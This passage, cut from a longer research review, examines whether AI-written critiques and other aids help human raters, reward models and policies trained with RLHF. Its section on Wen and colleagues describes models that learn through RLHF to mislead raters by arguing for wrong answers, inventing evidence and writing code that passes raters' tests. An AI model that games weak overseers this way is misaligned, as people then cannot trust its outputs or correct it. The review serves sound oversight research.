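Finding more flaws does not necessarily change which output a rater prefers. In the results on misleading summaries, raters missed the hidden flaw 73% of the time without critiques and 55% of the time with them. Suppose these raters had to choose between a misleading summary and an honest one, and everyone who found the flaw chose the honest one. If everyone who missed it preferred the misleading summary, critiques would make the labels much more accurate, but most labels would still favour the misleading summary, so training would still reward it. If those who missed it chose at random, critiques would reduce the share of wrong choices from about 37% to 28%, but training would have favoured the honest summary even without them.

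Saunders and colleagues had first tried to measure the effect of critiques on comparisons directly. They treated the majority choice of five unassisted raters as correct and tested whether critiques brought a single rater closer to it. Critiques written by people produced a statistically significant improvement, while those written by the model produced a small one that could have been noise. Assistance did make comparisons faster. The researchers abandoned the test because it needed much more labelling to show any effect. They studied how well raters found flaws instead, partly because they expected an effect to be easiest to measure there.

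Their answer key also made it hard to detect the most valuable kind of help, which is helping raters catch errors that most of them would miss. If four of the five unassisted raters miss a subtle error, the majority choice is wrong, and an assisted rater who notices the error is marked wrong. Comparing raters with the majority vote can still show whether critiques reduce random error.

Experts don't always provide a better answer key. In *Expert Evaluation and the Limits of Human Feedback* (Jafari, Rust and colleagues, 2026), three psychiatrists used the same rubric to rate 360 AI answers about mental health. Their agreement was between 0.087 and 0.295 on a statistic for which 1 is perfect and 0.40 is often the minimum acceptable value. They disagreed most about suicide and self-harm. Interviews suggested that they were consistently applying different clinical philosophies rather than making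 careless mistakes. The study did not involve critiques, but it shows that some outputs may have no agreed answer that a critique could help a rater reach.

McAleese and colleagues avoided this problem by using competition programming, where a test suite can establish which program is correct. They sampled many solutions to hard problems and paired one that passed the tests with one that failed. Raters had 20 minutes to pick the passing program without running the code. Some saw a critique of each program and others saw none. Accuracy fell steeply as the problems became harder. Critiques raised accuracy slightly, but the difference was not statistically significant.

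This null result deserves more weight than its place in an appendix suggests. It comes from the paper's only direct test of whether critiques help raters choose the better of two outputs, and the test's answer key doesn't depend on human opinion. The problems were also hard enough that raters struggled without help, which is when critiques are supposed to be most useful.

The result is limited by the critic, an early model of GPT-4's size that was used without the search method and wrote only one critique for each program. McAleese and colleagues suspect the test was unfair, because they had spent far more computing power on finding the solutions than on criticising them. A non-significant difference also doesn't prove that critiques had no effect. The researchers expected the same test to become informative with more capable critics.

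A simple calculation shows how a critic can find many bugs without helping much with the choice. Let $h$ be the chance that it reports a serious bug in the failing program and $f$ the chance that it reports one in the passing program. Suppose that the rater has no opinion of their own, picks the program without a reported bug, and guesses if the critic treats both alike. If the two reports are independent, the rater is correct with probability

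$$\tfrac{1}{2} + \tfrac{1}{2}(h - f)$$

Suppose half the programs have bugs and a rater always accepts the critic's verdict. If the critic flags 70% of the buggy programs and 10% of the correct ones, the rater is right 80% of the time. If it flags 60% of the correct ones, the rater is right only 55% of the time. A study that counts only the real bugs found would give both critics the same score.

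Newer models still report problems that don't exist. *Are LLMs Reliable Code Reviewers?* (2026) tested whether language models could judge if programs met a written description of the task. The models often rejected correct programs, and more elaborate instructions could make this error more common. The models also accepted some faulty programs, and their explanations did not always match the real basis for their verdicts.

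Saunders and colleagues found a different weakness when they used critiques to choose among several summaries. The model critiqued each summary, a person judged how severe the criticism was, and the researchers kept the summary with the mildest criticism. Showing the person eight critiques worked better than showing one carefully selected critique. But choosing by the model's own direct prediction of whether a summary had flaws worked better than either method. The model apparently detected problems that its critiques did not explain to people.

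### Stronger assistants and over-reliance

Current critics may be able to do more than those tested in 2022 and 2024. Saunders and colleagues found that larger models wrote summaries that were harder to criticise, but that their ability to criticise their own summaries improved faster. They saw no strong reason to assume this would always hold, and the results on artificial tasks were less clear.

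Relatively few experiments test newer critics on people. Former Google DeepMind researchers founded the nonprofit Sampura Research to work on combining human and AI judgment. In their announcement, *Sampura Research: Human-AI Complementarity for Alignment*, they write that most research in this area replaces human judges with language models, partly because this is cheaper and faster.

A stronger critic also doesn't remove the risk of over-reliance, in which people trust wrong advice and judge worse than they would alone. *An Approach to Technical AGI Safety and Security* (Google DeepMind, 2025) warns that a rater who receives a persuasive explanation might always defer to it, and so add nothing to the AI's own verdict.

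*Programmers Are Poor and Overconfident Judges of LLM-Generated Assertions* (Kaufman and Murali, 2026) tested how well 86 Python programmers judged assertions, which are statements about what must be true when a program runs. The programmers judged correct assertions accurately 74% of the time but incorrect ones only 49% of the time, with about equal confidence. Low-quality explanations increased their confidence and cut the odds of a correct judgment by 42%, so a programmer who would otherwise be right 60% of the time would be right about 47% of the time. These explanations described what the code did rather than critiquing it, but a rater who reads a bad critique faces a similar task.

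The effort of disagreeing may also matter. CriticGPT's raters started with a completed form, so keeping a false comment took less effort than checking and deleting it. In *Bias in the Loop* (2025), people checked labels that an AI had filled in for tables of emissions data, and they showed a weak tendency to save work by reporting too few errors. People who liked AI less were more accurate because they let fewer errors pass, though more than half of the participants did not answer the questions about their attitudes. The AI's accuracy on the first three tables had no visible effect on how people handled the next seven, which suggests that a few early mistakes by a critic may not be enough to make raters more careful.

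People can also follow suggestions when there is no clear right answer. *Just Put a Human in the Loop?* (2025) found that a language model's suggestions influenced crowdworkers' labels on a deliberately ambiguous task. It is uncertain whether specialists would resist such suggestions better.

In the most detailed recent experiment, Jain, Bridgers and colleagues at Google DeepMind (*Human-AI Complementarity*, 2025) asked raters to judge whether sentences from Gemini's answers were factually accurate. Their assistant split each sentence into claims, searched the web, selected quotations, explained its reasoning and gave a verdict. They ran the assistant 50 times on each sentence, took the most common verdict, and measured confidence by the share of runs that agreed with it.

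They then tested nine forms of assistance, each with a separate group of raters. The main analysis covered 280 sentences on which the assistant had low confidence and was right only 60.5% of the time. Raters working alone were right 69.3% of the time. Those who saw search results and quotations, but no reasoning or verdict, were right 73.3% of the time. This was the only form of assistance that produced a statistically significant overall benefit. Because nine forms were tested, some of that benefit could be luck.

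Separating the assistant's correct and incorrect verdicts helps explain the difference. Raters who saw the assistant's full reasoning and verdicts were 84% to 86% accurate when it was right, compared with 71.3% for raters working alone, but they did significantly worse than unassisted raters when it was wrong. The gains and losses roughly cancelled out, even though the instructions repeatedly warned that the assistant could be mistaken.

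Quotations alone raised accuracy from 71.3% to 79.3% when the assistant was right. When it was wrong, accuracy was 64.0% with quotations and 61.5% without help, not a significant difference. Another group saw arguments for both possible verdicts, similar to a one-round debate. Their accuracy barely changed whether the assistant was right or wrong, perhaps because they had twice as much text to read and ignored it.

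A critique tells the rater what is wrong, so most critiques resemble the reasoning and verdicts more than the bare quotations. The results suggest that critics should give raters something they can check themselves. In the `/safedir` example, a path that gets past the security check would help more than a confident statement that the program is insecure. Jain and colleagues did not test this kind of critique, and many factual claims are much harder to check than a file path.

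### Does the rater improve on the critic?

Critiques can help raters without making them better judges than the critic. On natural mistakes in code, raters preferred CriticGPT's critiques to those of unassisted people 62.8% of the time, and they preferred critiques by people working with CriticGPT to the same baseline 60.4% of the time. McAleese and colleagues report overlapping confidence intervals for the two figures, so the data don't show which was better. Adding a person didn't make the critiques more comprehensive, but it did reduce hallucinated bugs and trivial complaints. At a given level of comprehensiveness, people working with CriticGPT made fewer spurious claims than CriticGPT alone did at any setting.

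For factual claims, Jain and colleagues found that the AI alone was more accurate than the raters, even when the raters had help. Combining the two worked only when the researchers divided the sentences between the AI and the raters, keeping the AI's verdict when its confidence was above 62% and otherwise using the raters' majority verdict.

| Method | Accuracy on all 1,918 sentences |
|---|---|
| One unassisted rater, on average | 75.1% |
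| Majority of unassisted raters | 80.6% |
| AI alone | 87.7% |
| AI, with unassisted raters on low-confidence sentences | 89.3% |
| AI, with raters who saw quotations on low-confidence sentences | 91.3% |

The division worked because the AI and the raters made partly different mistakes. On the low-confidence sentences, the majority vote of unassisted raters was right 71.3% of the time, compared with 60.5% for the AI. The method needs an AI whose confidence is a good guide to its accuracy. The 62% threshold was also picked using the same sentences used to measure the result, so the gain might be smaller on new ones.

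The table's last gain, from 89.3% to 91.3%, is even less certain. The lower score comes from the first round of the experiment, while many of the raters behind the higher one had taken part before. Jain and colleagues acknowledge that practice may have contributed to the increase.

In a later round, the average accuracy of unassisted raters on the full set rose from 75.1% to 82.7%, which showed how much practice could matter. Dividing the work between the AI and these unassisted raters gave 90.3% accuracy. Quotations no longer improved raters' accuracy significantly, and showing raters the AI's reasoning, verdict and confidence now made them significantly less accurate than they were working alone.

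If accuracy is the only goal, these results often favour using the AI's own verdict instead of an assisted label. Jain and colleagues still see reasons to keep people involved, since people are the authority on their own preferences and the weaknesses of people and AI together may be harder for a policy to exploit than those of either alone. They did not train a policy, so they did not test the second reason. Because the effect of assistance changed with practice, a benefit measured in the first weeks of labelling may disappear, or turn into harm, as the same raters gain experience.

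## Reward models trained on labels from assisted raters

Only one published experiment appears to have trained reward models on labels that the same raters produced with and without AI help. It is a small part of *Skywork-Reward-V2*, a paper from Skywork AI. The reward model averaged 74.2 on a set of benchmarks when the raters had help, compared with 71.4 when they didn't. This is the most direct evidence for the second step of the claim, that better labels make a better reward model. But the raters had much more than critiques to help them, and the experiment used their labels in an unusual way to train the reward model.

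### From the rater to the reward model

The Skywork team collected about 40 million pairs of outputs from more than 40 public sources. Each pair already had a label marking one output as better, often chosen by a language model. The team then decided which labels to trust, a process it called curation.

Curation started with 80,000 seed pairs and ran for eight rounds, which covered roughly a million pairs. In each round, raters checked some of the pairs, which became "gold" data. Language models labelled further pairs, with up to eight similar gold pairs in the prompt as examples. The team trained the reward model on these AI labels, tested it on the gold data, and searched the public pool for more pairs like the ones it had ranked wrongly. A later stage filtered the rest of the pool without raters, using language models and two reward models, one trained only on rater-checked pairs. The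 team trained the final reward models, which have between 0.6 and 8 billion parameters, on the 26 million pairs that remained.

In this pipeline, a rater's label influences the reward model largely by serving as an example for the language models that produce other labels. If a rater looks up a film and finds that the preferred plot summary gets the ending wrong, the checked pair can guide the models when they label other summaries. The accuracy of one rater's label can therefore affect the accuracy of several others.

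For each pair, the raters had five AI-written attributes: the type of task, whether it had an objective answer, how controversial it was, what qualities a user would want, and a guideline for judging that pair. They had to check facts with a search engine and have a language model run any code whose correctness was in doubt. They could also consult models such as GPT-4o, Claude 3.7 Sonnet, Gemini 2.5 Pro and DeepSeek-R1, but were not allowed to leave the decision entirely to a model. To save time, the team had language models mark many outputs as correct or incorrect in advance, and raters could see those verdicts as they read.

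### The comparison

The experiment covers only the first of the eight rounds. Repeating all eight was not feasible because each round depends on the previous one and labelling took about nine months in total. The same raters labelled a different subset of pairs in each of the three conditions, so they could not reuse answers they remembered. The subsets had similar mixtures of tasks, objectivity and controversy. All three conditions started from a reward model trained on the filtered seed data.

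| What the raters had | Average score | Gain over the starting model |
|---|---|---|
| Starting model, before this labelling | 71.0 | |
| Only the conversation and the two outputs | 71.4 | +0.4 |
| AI-written attributes as well | 72.1 | +1.1 |
| Full protocol, with search engines, code execution and language models | 74.2 | +3.2 |

The full protocol beat unassisted labelling by 2.8 points. The attributes account for 0.7 points of this gain, and the tools and detailed rules for the other 2.1.

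### Could the difference be noise?

Before the experiment, the team trained a reward model on each of the three subsets, and the models' scores differed by up to 0.6 points. The gain from unassisted labels was only 0.4 points, so the experiment cannot establish that unassisted raters improved the reward model at all. The advantage of adding attributes is also hard to distinguish from a difference between subsets. The advantage of the full protocol is much larger, and 2.2 points of it would remain even if the full 0.6-point difference had worked in its favour.

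Training the same reward model twice can also produce slightly different scores. The paper reports one score for each condition, with no repeated runs or error bars, so the size of this variation is unknown. Another experiment in the paper allows a rough estimate. A reward model trained on uncurated data scored between 70.0 and 72.5 over the eight rounds, and its score changed by at most 1.5 points between neighbouring rounds. These changes probably overstate the noise, because the rounds also added new data. A difference of 2.8 points is therefore unlikely to be pure chance, but the true effect could easily be a point smaller or larger.

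Practice is another possible explanation. The Skywork paper does not give the order of the three conditions, and if the raters worked without help first and used the full protocol last, they may have become better at the task. This concern is serious because unassisted raters became much more accurate between rounds in the experiments by Jain and colleagues.

It also does not give how long raters spent in each one. Across the project, a label took between 10 seconds and five minutes and cost between $0.10 and $0.70. If labels made under the full protocol took three times as long as unassisted ones, a fair comparison would use three times as many unassisted labels.

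But more labels might not have closed the gap. In another test, the team added 12 million uncurated pairs and still failed to beat the starting model. Random errors should partly cancel out with that much data, so probably either the public labels contained many systematic errors or the extra pairs added little useful information. Language models produced many of those labels, so labels from unassisted raters might not show the same pattern.

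Assistance could also have changed the amount of training data. Raters discarded pairs when they couldn't tell which output was better, and a rater with a search engine can judge more pairs than one without. Without a count of the pairs kept in each condition, it is impossible to separate the effect of better labels from that of a larger or clearer set of examples.

Finally, the project had fewer than 20 raters, and some of them also wrote the paper. An author who hoped the protocol would work might have taken more care when using it.

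### What the reward model learned from

The 74.2 in the best condition probably reflects the benefit of AI labels guided by the raters' work as well as the raters' own labels. In a companion experiment, curation by raters added 2.3 points and giving language models similar gold examples added another 0.9, which together equal the full protocol's gain of 3.2 points. The team also writes that it left all other components of its method unchanged in the comparison of raters.

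The gain could be smaller for a developer who trains a reward model directly on assisted labels, because they would not get the extra benefit of improved AI labels. The comparison is still fair, because the language models presumably did the same job in all three conditions.

The reward model trained only on rater-checked pairs is closer to that simpler case. When the team used it to filter public data, people agreed with 84% of its decisions to keep a label and 88% of its decisions to reverse one. For the best reward model trained on AI labels, the figures were 78% and 79%. Learning directly from assisted raters seems to have worked well, but the team did not train a matching model on unassisted labels.

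Unlike ordinary labelling, curation can also discard a pair when a rater finds a flaw, instead of giving it the correct label. Raters in the companion experiment filtered the data this way. Removing the `/safedir` pair would stop the reward model from learning to prefer the insecure program but would not teach it to prefer the secure one. The comparison of raters probably also used filtering alone, since its best score of 74.2 is close to the 74.0 that the pipeline reached after one round of filtering. Filtering and reversing the wrong labels brought the score to 77.0.

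Reversing labels continued to help in later rounds. After eight rounds, the reward model scored 79.0 with filtering alone and 83.0 with reversed pairs added to the training data. The team repeated the process without human guidance, using only language models and its best reward model. Adding reversed labels then lowered the score in seven of nine measurements, though the final score was slightly higher with them (74.5) than without them (74.2). Labels reversed with guidance from assisted raters were evidently more trustworthy than those reversed by AI alone. Since no version used unassisted raters, it is unclear how much of that trustworthiness came from the tools.

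### How much of the help was critique?

A rater who asks a language model what is wrong with an answer receives a critique. But the full protocol combined such conversations with several other kinds of help, and the experiment did not test them separately. About 40% of the prompts in the dataset were requests for information, many of which a search engine can help with, and 33% concerned coding, where running the code is often useful. These two tools alone could account for the 2.1 points that the full protocol added to the attributes.

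Wrong verdicts misled raters in the experiments by Jain and colleagues. The Skywork raters had access to both evidence and advance verdicts, so the overall gain could be the net effect of a benefit from search results and some harm from wrong verdicts.

The five-minute limit on labelling time probably also kept raters in all three conditions of the Skywork experiment from catching flaws that take half an hour to confirm, which are the kind critiques are supposed to help with. Raters in the CriticGPT study took far longer and still missed many bugs.

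A separate test roughly indicates how often the tools changed a label. The team relabelled its gold data in several ways and measured agreement with the original labels, which raters had made under the full protocol.

| Method of relabelling | Agreement on objective pairs | Agreement on subjective pairs |
|---|---|---|
| Raters without language-model tools | 81% | 76% |
| Language models alone | 75% | 63% |
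| Language models with human curation | 87% | 77% |
| Language models with human curation and retrieved gold examples | 93% | 84% |

On objective pairs, raters without the tools disagreed with the gold label 19% of the time. This is an upper limit on the tools' effect, because two raters with the same tools would also sometimes disagree. The gold labels are not an independent standard, because a language model may have persuaded the original rater to accept a false claim. A rater who later rejected that claim without help would be counted as wrong.

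The 24% disagreement on subjective pairs is harder to interpret, because a changed label on a question of taste isn't necessarily more accurate. The team acknowledges that its protocol restricts raters' freedom and may miss minority preferences.

### What the benchmark average leaves out

An average score cannot show whether the reward model became better at detecting subtle errors, but *RM-Bench*, one of the benchmarks the team used, is well suited to testing this. It contains pairs of answers that differ by only a few words, some of which introduce a factual error, and on its hardest level the wrong answer has the more attractive style. The finished 8-billion-parameter Skywork model ranks 86.5% of these hard pairs correctly, compared with 49.3% for its predecessor. Assisted raters who no longer rewarded polished mistakes could explain this improvement, but so could differences in the amount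 and source of the two models' training data. The team did not report a separate *RM-Bench* score in its comparison of raters.

The benchmarks and the tools may also have the same biases. GPT-4 supplied the ratings for one benchmark, *RMB*, though people checked the data, and the assisted raters could consult GPT-4o, among other models. If related models rate the same style highly, assisted labels can raise a reward model's score on *RMB* without being more accurate. Other benchmarks in the set avoid this problem by using questions whose answers a program can check. The gain from assistance would be much more convincing if it also appeared on those.

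*One Bias After Another* (2026) examines the finished models more independently. It tests five reward models, including three from the Skywork family, for biases and relates those biases to accuracy on reasoning and knowledge questions. As of March, the 8-billion-parameter Skywork model based on Llama still led the *RewardBench 2* leaderboard. The three Skywork models share a training pipeline but started from different language models, so comparing them can link a bias to the starting model but not to the way raters worked.

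### Did the improvement require people?

In the companion experiment, curation by language models alone improved the reward model by 0.1 points, which the team says may be noise, while curation by raters improved it by 2.3 points. Unassisted raters added only 0.4 points in the other experiment, so people and AI together may improve the reward model much more than either does alone.

That conclusion is too strong because the comparison mixes the value of a person with the value of the tools. The raters could search the web, have code executed and consult reasoning models, while the AI judges in the early rounds were mostly ordinary chat models. A fairer test would give a language model the same tools and let it decide alone. The team also suggests that weak AI judges may explain the poor result.

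By the end of the project, AI judges were doing much better. The combined verdicts of all the language models the team had used for labelling, including newer ones with web search, averaged 86.0 on seven benchmarks, compared with 85.8 for the best reward model trained on the 26 million curated pairs. An experimental version of the reward model that was also trained on reversed labels reached 88.6. The combined judges beat both reward models on the two benchmarks that test correctness, and the team reports that language models were more reliable than its raters on mathematics and coding. For objective questions, the best use of a strong assistant might therefore be to label the data itself.

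*Unsupervised Elicitation of Language Models* (2025) removed human raters from the labelling altogether. The researchers had the pretrained version of Claude 4 Sonnet label 5,000 pairs, trained a reward model on those labels, and compared it with one trained on production-quality human labels. They then used each reward model to train a chat assistant. The two assistants performed equally well on average. The one trained without human labels did better on chat and safety, and the other did better on mathematics and code, perhaps because human labels were more accurate there.

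This experiment evaluates a policy trained from its labels, which the Skywork comparison does not. But it replaces the raters instead of assisting them, so it cannot show how much critiques would have helped them. It does set a high standard for assisted labels, because a developer who can get an equally good policy without raters has to justify paying for both the raters and their assistant.

### Policies trained against the finished reward models

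An appendix to *Skywork-Reward-V2* reports the results of reinforcement learning with two small language models. The team trained each model against older and newer Skywork reward models, then averaged the results across four chat benchmarks.

| Stage of training | Llama-3.1-8B | Qwen2.5-7B |
|---|---|---|
| After fine-tuning on example answers | 33.2 | 40.0 |
| After reinforcement learning with the older 8B reward model | 31.6 | 45.9 |
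| After reinforcement learning with the older 27B reward model | 34.4 | 49.0 |
| After reinforcement learning with the new 4B reward model | 38.2 | 50.2 |
| After reinforcement learning with the new 8B reward model | 40.9 | 52.3 |

The new reward models produced better policies in both cases, and training against the older 8B model made the Llama policy worse. This is evidence that the choice of reward model matters, but it does not isolate the effect of helping raters, because the new reward models also had far more training data, most of it labelled or filtered by AI. The reward models needed for that comparison, which scored 71.4 and 74.2, already existed, but the team did not train policies against them. Their scores are a weak basis for predicting how those policies would compare, since accuracy is only a rough guide to policy quality.

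The human evaluation in the same appendix measured how often reward models agreed with people on an internal set of pairs. The new 8B model agreed 81.2% of the time, compared with 74.3% for GPT-4o. People did not judge the trained policies' answers.

Amazon's *Rufus-Air* tested one of the new reward models, the 8B Skywork model based on Qwen3, on a much larger policy with 106 billion parameters. The last stage of the policy's training used this reward model along with a penalty for long answers. On *Arena-Hard v2*, where another language model judges the answers, the policy's win rate rose from 83.1% to 89.1% on hard prompts and from 38.6% to 53.0% on creative writing. The other benchmarks the team monitored during this stage changed by at most 1.3 points.

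A reward model developed with assisted raters can therefore improve a large policy, at least as judged by an AI. But the Amazon team did not train a second policy against a reward model from unassisted labels, so the improvement might have been just as large without assisted raters. The win rates also measure general quality, so they could rise even if subtle errors became more common.

The failed attempts are more informative about the reward model's limits. The team first considered several sources of prompts. On one, *HelpSteer3*, the reward model scored the better output in each existing pair an average of 6.7 points above the worse one, a wider gap than on either of the other two datasets. Yet its scores for the policy's new answers to the same prompts were inconsistent. The reward rose slowly during training, while the policy became worse at scientific reasoning and following instructions.

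The reward model was also unreliable at scoring the policy's answers to prompts with complicated constraints and prompts for agents, so the team excluded those prompts. Subtle errors seem especially likely on such tasks, and the raters' tools did not make the reward model reliable on them. The team eventually used 75,815 prompts from *HH-RLHF*, an older dataset with much shorter answers, after removing defective examples that had damaged coding and instruction following in an earlier attempt.

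### Help that changes the reward model instead of the label

*Influencing Humans to Conform to Preference Models for RLHF* (2025) is the closest other comparison involving people, but it taught them a rule for judging instead of giving them an assistant. One group learned to compare behaviours by the total reward each collected, and another by regret, meaning how far each behaviour fell short of the best possible choices. A control group learned neither rule. The researchers then inferred a reward function from each group's choices.

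When the researchers used the matching regret model, labels from the regret group led to nearly optimal behaviour more often than labels from the control group. Labels from the group trained to add up rewards gave comparatively poor results, even with the model that matched that training. So changing how people judge can improve what a system learns from them, but the effect depends on what they learn to look for, and the same may be true of critiques.

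Experiments that give critiques to the reward model are easier to run because they can reuse existing labels. In *Improving Reward Models with Synthetic Critiques*, which used 5,000 human comparisons, the benefit depended on the starting model. With critiques from GPT-4 Turbo, accuracy on reasoning questions rose from 54.5% to 75.0% for a reward model based on the 7-billion-parameter LLaMA 2, but fell from 90.3% to 87.1% for one based on Command R, which had already undergone further training. These experiments did not test whether raters would have changed their labels after reading the same critiques.

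Yu, Chen and colleagues (2025), in *Self-Generated Critiques Boost Reward Modeling for Language Models*, trained reward models to write their own critiques before scoring an output. They first had a language model criticise and score both outputs in each pair several times, and dropped the pair if the average scores contradicted the human label. They report accuracy gains of 3.7% to 7.3% over standard reward models and AI judges.

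That rule makes sense when the human label is correct. But if the rater preferred the insecure `/safedir` program and the critiques identify the vulnerability, the critiques contradict the label, so the rule removes the pair from the training data. With assisted labelling, the rater would see the critique and could correct the mistake.

*EnGRICH* (Li, Wang and colleagues, 2026) uses critiques written by people. It combines 12,000 comparisons that have human critiques with 48,000 that have only labels. An auxiliary model learned from the human critiques which points a good critique should cover, then helped to train a reward model that writes critiques before choosing an output. This reward model outperformed the study's baselines on seven benchmarks. As in the work by Yu and colleagues, the existing label determines which choice counts as correct. A critique earns credit for its content only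 if the reward model's choice matches the label, so a critique that correctly exposes a flaw the rater missed earns nothing if it leads to the opposite choice.

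## Policies trained on human judgments made with other kinds of help

The Skywork comparison of raters covered reward models but not policies. Other teams have trained policies on labels from assisted raters, but those raters were given quotations to check or a smaller task to judge rather than critiques. Only one project also trained an otherwise equivalent policy without the help, and it used a language model in place of the raters during training.

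### How far approval and correctness can separate

Wen, Zhong and colleagues (2024), in *Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF*, measured the harm that assistance is meant to prevent. They had people judge a model's outputs from before and after RLHF on two tasks with known correct answers. (This is a different team from the one that trained reward models on randomly flipped labels.)

For the first task, a 7-billion-parameter Llama 2 model answered questions about passages of about 5,000 tokens. It chose one of two answers and argued for its choice, and raters had three minutes to decide which answer was right. For the second, a coding model of similar size wrote programs. Raters had 10 minutes to judge each program and could run it on tests of their own. The benchmark's own tests, an average of 34 per problem, determined whether the program was correct.

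The team used two reward models for the questions. One was trained to predict the verdicts people gave, without a time limit, on arguments for an answer. The other was trained on comparisons from Chatbot Arena, a public website where users compare the answers of two models. For programming, there were too few human ratings to train a reward model, so the researchers rewarded any program that passed the two simplest tests. This imitated their raters, who wrote an average of 2.4 simple tests per program in a pilot study. The test-based reward had a correlation of 0.59 with a rater's verdict, almost as high as the 0.63 between two raters.

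| Task and reward | Change in human approval | Raters' error rate, before and after RLHF | Wrong outputs that raters accepted, before and after |
|---|---|---|---|
| Questions, verdicts on arguments | +6.0 points | 42.9% → 58.5% | 41.0% → 65.1% |
| Questions, Chatbot Arena | +9.4 points | 40.8% → 48.2% | 46.7% → 70.2% |
| Programming, two simplest tests | +14.3 points | 31.3% → 45.7% | 29.6% → 47.9% |

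Correctness barely rose in any of the three cases. With the first reward model, raters ended up wrong 58.5% of the time, which is worse than random guessing. They used the full three minutes on the questions both before and after RLHF, and spent slightly longer on the programs written after it, so they had not become lazier. The change was also widespread rather than caused by a few gullible people, since between 71% and 90% of raters made more errors after RLHF, depending on the task and reward.

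The trained models argued more consistently for wrong answers and invented more convincing evidence. Their faulty programs were harder to read and often passed every test the rater wrote. In one example, the program written after RLHF passed all the rater's tests but only 26.8% of the benchmark's tests. The program written before RLHF failed the rater's tests but passed 58.3% of the benchmark's.

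Rater error may not explain the whole gap. The first reward model was trained on arguments by people and GPT-4, so the policy's own arguments may have fallen outside its training data, which is the cause of over-optimisation that Gao and colleagues emphasised. But the policy's wrong answers also persuaded people who had played no part in training it, so it had not merely found quirks of the reward model.

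Wen and colleagues also trained policies using true correctness as the reward. These policies did improve at the task, and when they were wrong they misled raters far less often. This supports the third step of the claim, that a better reward trains a better policy. However, using true correctness improves the reward much more than critiques could, and the experiment does not show how much a smaller improvement would help. Wen and colleagues mention critiques as a possible defence and call for tests on misleading errors, but did not run such a test.

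### Raters who could see the sources

Showing raters where an answer came from can make errors easier to catch. In *WebGPT*, Nakano, Hilton and colleagues (2021) fine-tuned OpenAI's GPT-3 to search the web, open pages and save passages as references before answering. Almost all the questions came from ELI5, a Reddit forum where people ask for simple explanations.

Raters compared two answers to the same question, each with its references. The full procedure had them rate the trustworthiness of the sources and mark how well the references supported each claim before giving an overall verdict, although most of these steps were usually optional. Raters did not have to research the facts themselves. A comparison took about 10 minutes on average, so the 21,500 comparisons took roughly 3,600 hours. Nakano et al. expected references to make raters agree more often. They report 73% agreement between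 raters but give no figure for raters without references.

The team trained a reward model on the overall verdicts from about 16,000 comparisons. Its best system drew 64 answers from a 175-billion-parameter model and kept the one the reward model scored highest. Raters preferred the system's answers to those written by people using the same browser 56% of the time. These raters followed the procedure used to produce the training labels, so any bias in that procedure would have favoured the policy. To avoid this problem, a second test used new raters who saw no references and had only brief instructions. They preferred the system's answers to the most popular Reddit answers 69% of the time.

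None of these figures measures the benefit of showing references. Raters also preferred best-of-64 to the same model without selection 68% of the time, and preferred a policy trained with reinforcement learning to that model 58% of the time. These comparisons show the value of using the reward model, but the paper reports no reward model trained on labels from raters who saw only the answers. *WebGPT* therefore shows that training on labels made with sources is feasible, but not whether the sources helped.

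The WebGPT study also leaves open how the labels affected subtle errors. Nakano and colleagues believed that WebGPT invented fewer facts than GPT-3, but did not test this directly because raters found subtle inventions hard to spot. On TruthfulQA, a benchmark of questions that invite common misconceptions, 75% of WebGPT's answers were true, and 54% were both true and informative. Both figures were higher than GPT-3's, but GPT-3 had no browser, so the improvement may not have come from the labels.

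In *Teaching language models to support answers with verified quotes*, Menick, Trebacz and colleagues (2022) made the evidence easier to check. DeepMind's 280-billion-parameter GopherCite gave one quotation with each answer, and the software allowed only text that appeared word for word in the source. Raters judged whether each answer was plausible and whether the quotation was enough to establish it, then chose the better of two answers. The researchers used only raters who agreed with them on at least 85% of a set of test comparisons.

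They trained a reward model on 33,242 rated pairs and used it for both best-of-n and reinforcement learning. On 115 factual questions, raters found the fine-tuned model's first answer plausible and supported 50.4% of the time. Best-of-64 raised this to 80.0%, close to the 83.5% for reference answers chosen by people. On 121 questions that called for explanations, combining reinforcement learning with best-of-16 raised the figure from 36.4% to 66.9%. Again, these gains come from using the reward model, and the paper reports no policy trained on labels from raters who could not see the quotations. It too shows that training on assisted labels is feasible, but not that the assistance improves the policy.

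GopherCite's results on TruthfulQA show that help with judging whether an answer is supported may not help raters judge whether it is true. For example, when asked what drinking Red Bull gives you, the model answered "wings" and quoted an article about the company's slogan. Raters considered 59.3% of GopherCite's answers plausible and supported. When raters instead compared the answers with the benchmark's list of correct and incorrect ones, they rated only 22.2% both truthful and informative, about the same as the 21.2% for the original Gopher model. GopherCite was truthful less often than Gopher (22.4% against 31.0%), partly because it almost always attempted an informative answer.

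The raters' comments suggest they knew such answers were not literally true. They accepted the answers because the quotation did, in a way, support the claim. The problem came from what the researchers had asked them to judge, so more careful raters would not have solved it.

The policy also chooses its own evidence in both systems. Nakano and colleagues warn that their procedure rewards a policy for selecting references that raters will find convincing, even if those references give an unfair picture of the evidence. Menick and colleagues give the example of an answer that cites one study when several others have failed to replicate it, and a rater who sees only the quotation has no reason to object.

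### Raters who judged one part at a time

Giving raters sources doesn't help much if they would have to read a whole novel. *Recursively Summarizing Books with Human Feedback* (Wu, Ouyang and colleagues, 2021) divided each book into short passages. A GPT-3 model summarised the passages, then summarised groups of those summaries, and so on until it had summarised the whole book.

Raters compared two summaries of the same text, either a passage from the book or a series of summaries the model had already written. They judged each summary only against that text. Using raters who had read the whole book would have cost more than 50 times as much per label.

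The team trained a reward model on the comparisons and used it for reinforcement learning. For the final test, two people read each of 40 popular books published in 2020 and rated summaries of them. These judges could catch mistakes that the raters who labelled the training data could not see, so the test was unusually independent of the help those raters had received. Over 5% of the best model's summaries scored 6 out of 7, and over 15% scored 5, but the average was still well below that of human-written summaries.

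The 175-billion-parameter policy trained with reinforcement learning clearly beat one that only imitated human-written summaries, but it had also learned from much more data. In a fairer comparison on short passages, a smaller policy trained on 10,000 examples and 10,000 comparisons did better than one trained on 20,000 examples. Raters can read a short passage in full without help, so this result concerns the type of feedback rather than the effect of assistance. No policy was trained on judgments from people who had read whole books, so this study is also evidence that training on assisted judgments is feasible, not that it produces better policies.

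One result casts doubt on the value of the labels that depended most on the model's own work. Policies trained only on the opening passages of books and the first summary that combined them did about as well on whole books as policies trained on every level. The additional labels, including all those from the highest levels, brought no visible gain. Wu and colleagues suspect that errors build up from one level to the next, and that each round of training changes the summaries used at the next level.

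Their example from *Pride and Prejudice* shows how such an error can survive. Someone asks for a character's hand, meaning a dance, but the model saw only that passage and summarised it as a marriage proposal. A rater at the next level sees the proposal in the text to be summarised, cannot tell that it never happened, and may even prefer a summary that includes it. Dividing the task made each judgment easier but created a systematic error that a reader of the whole chapter would not have made.

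### Judging after the consequences

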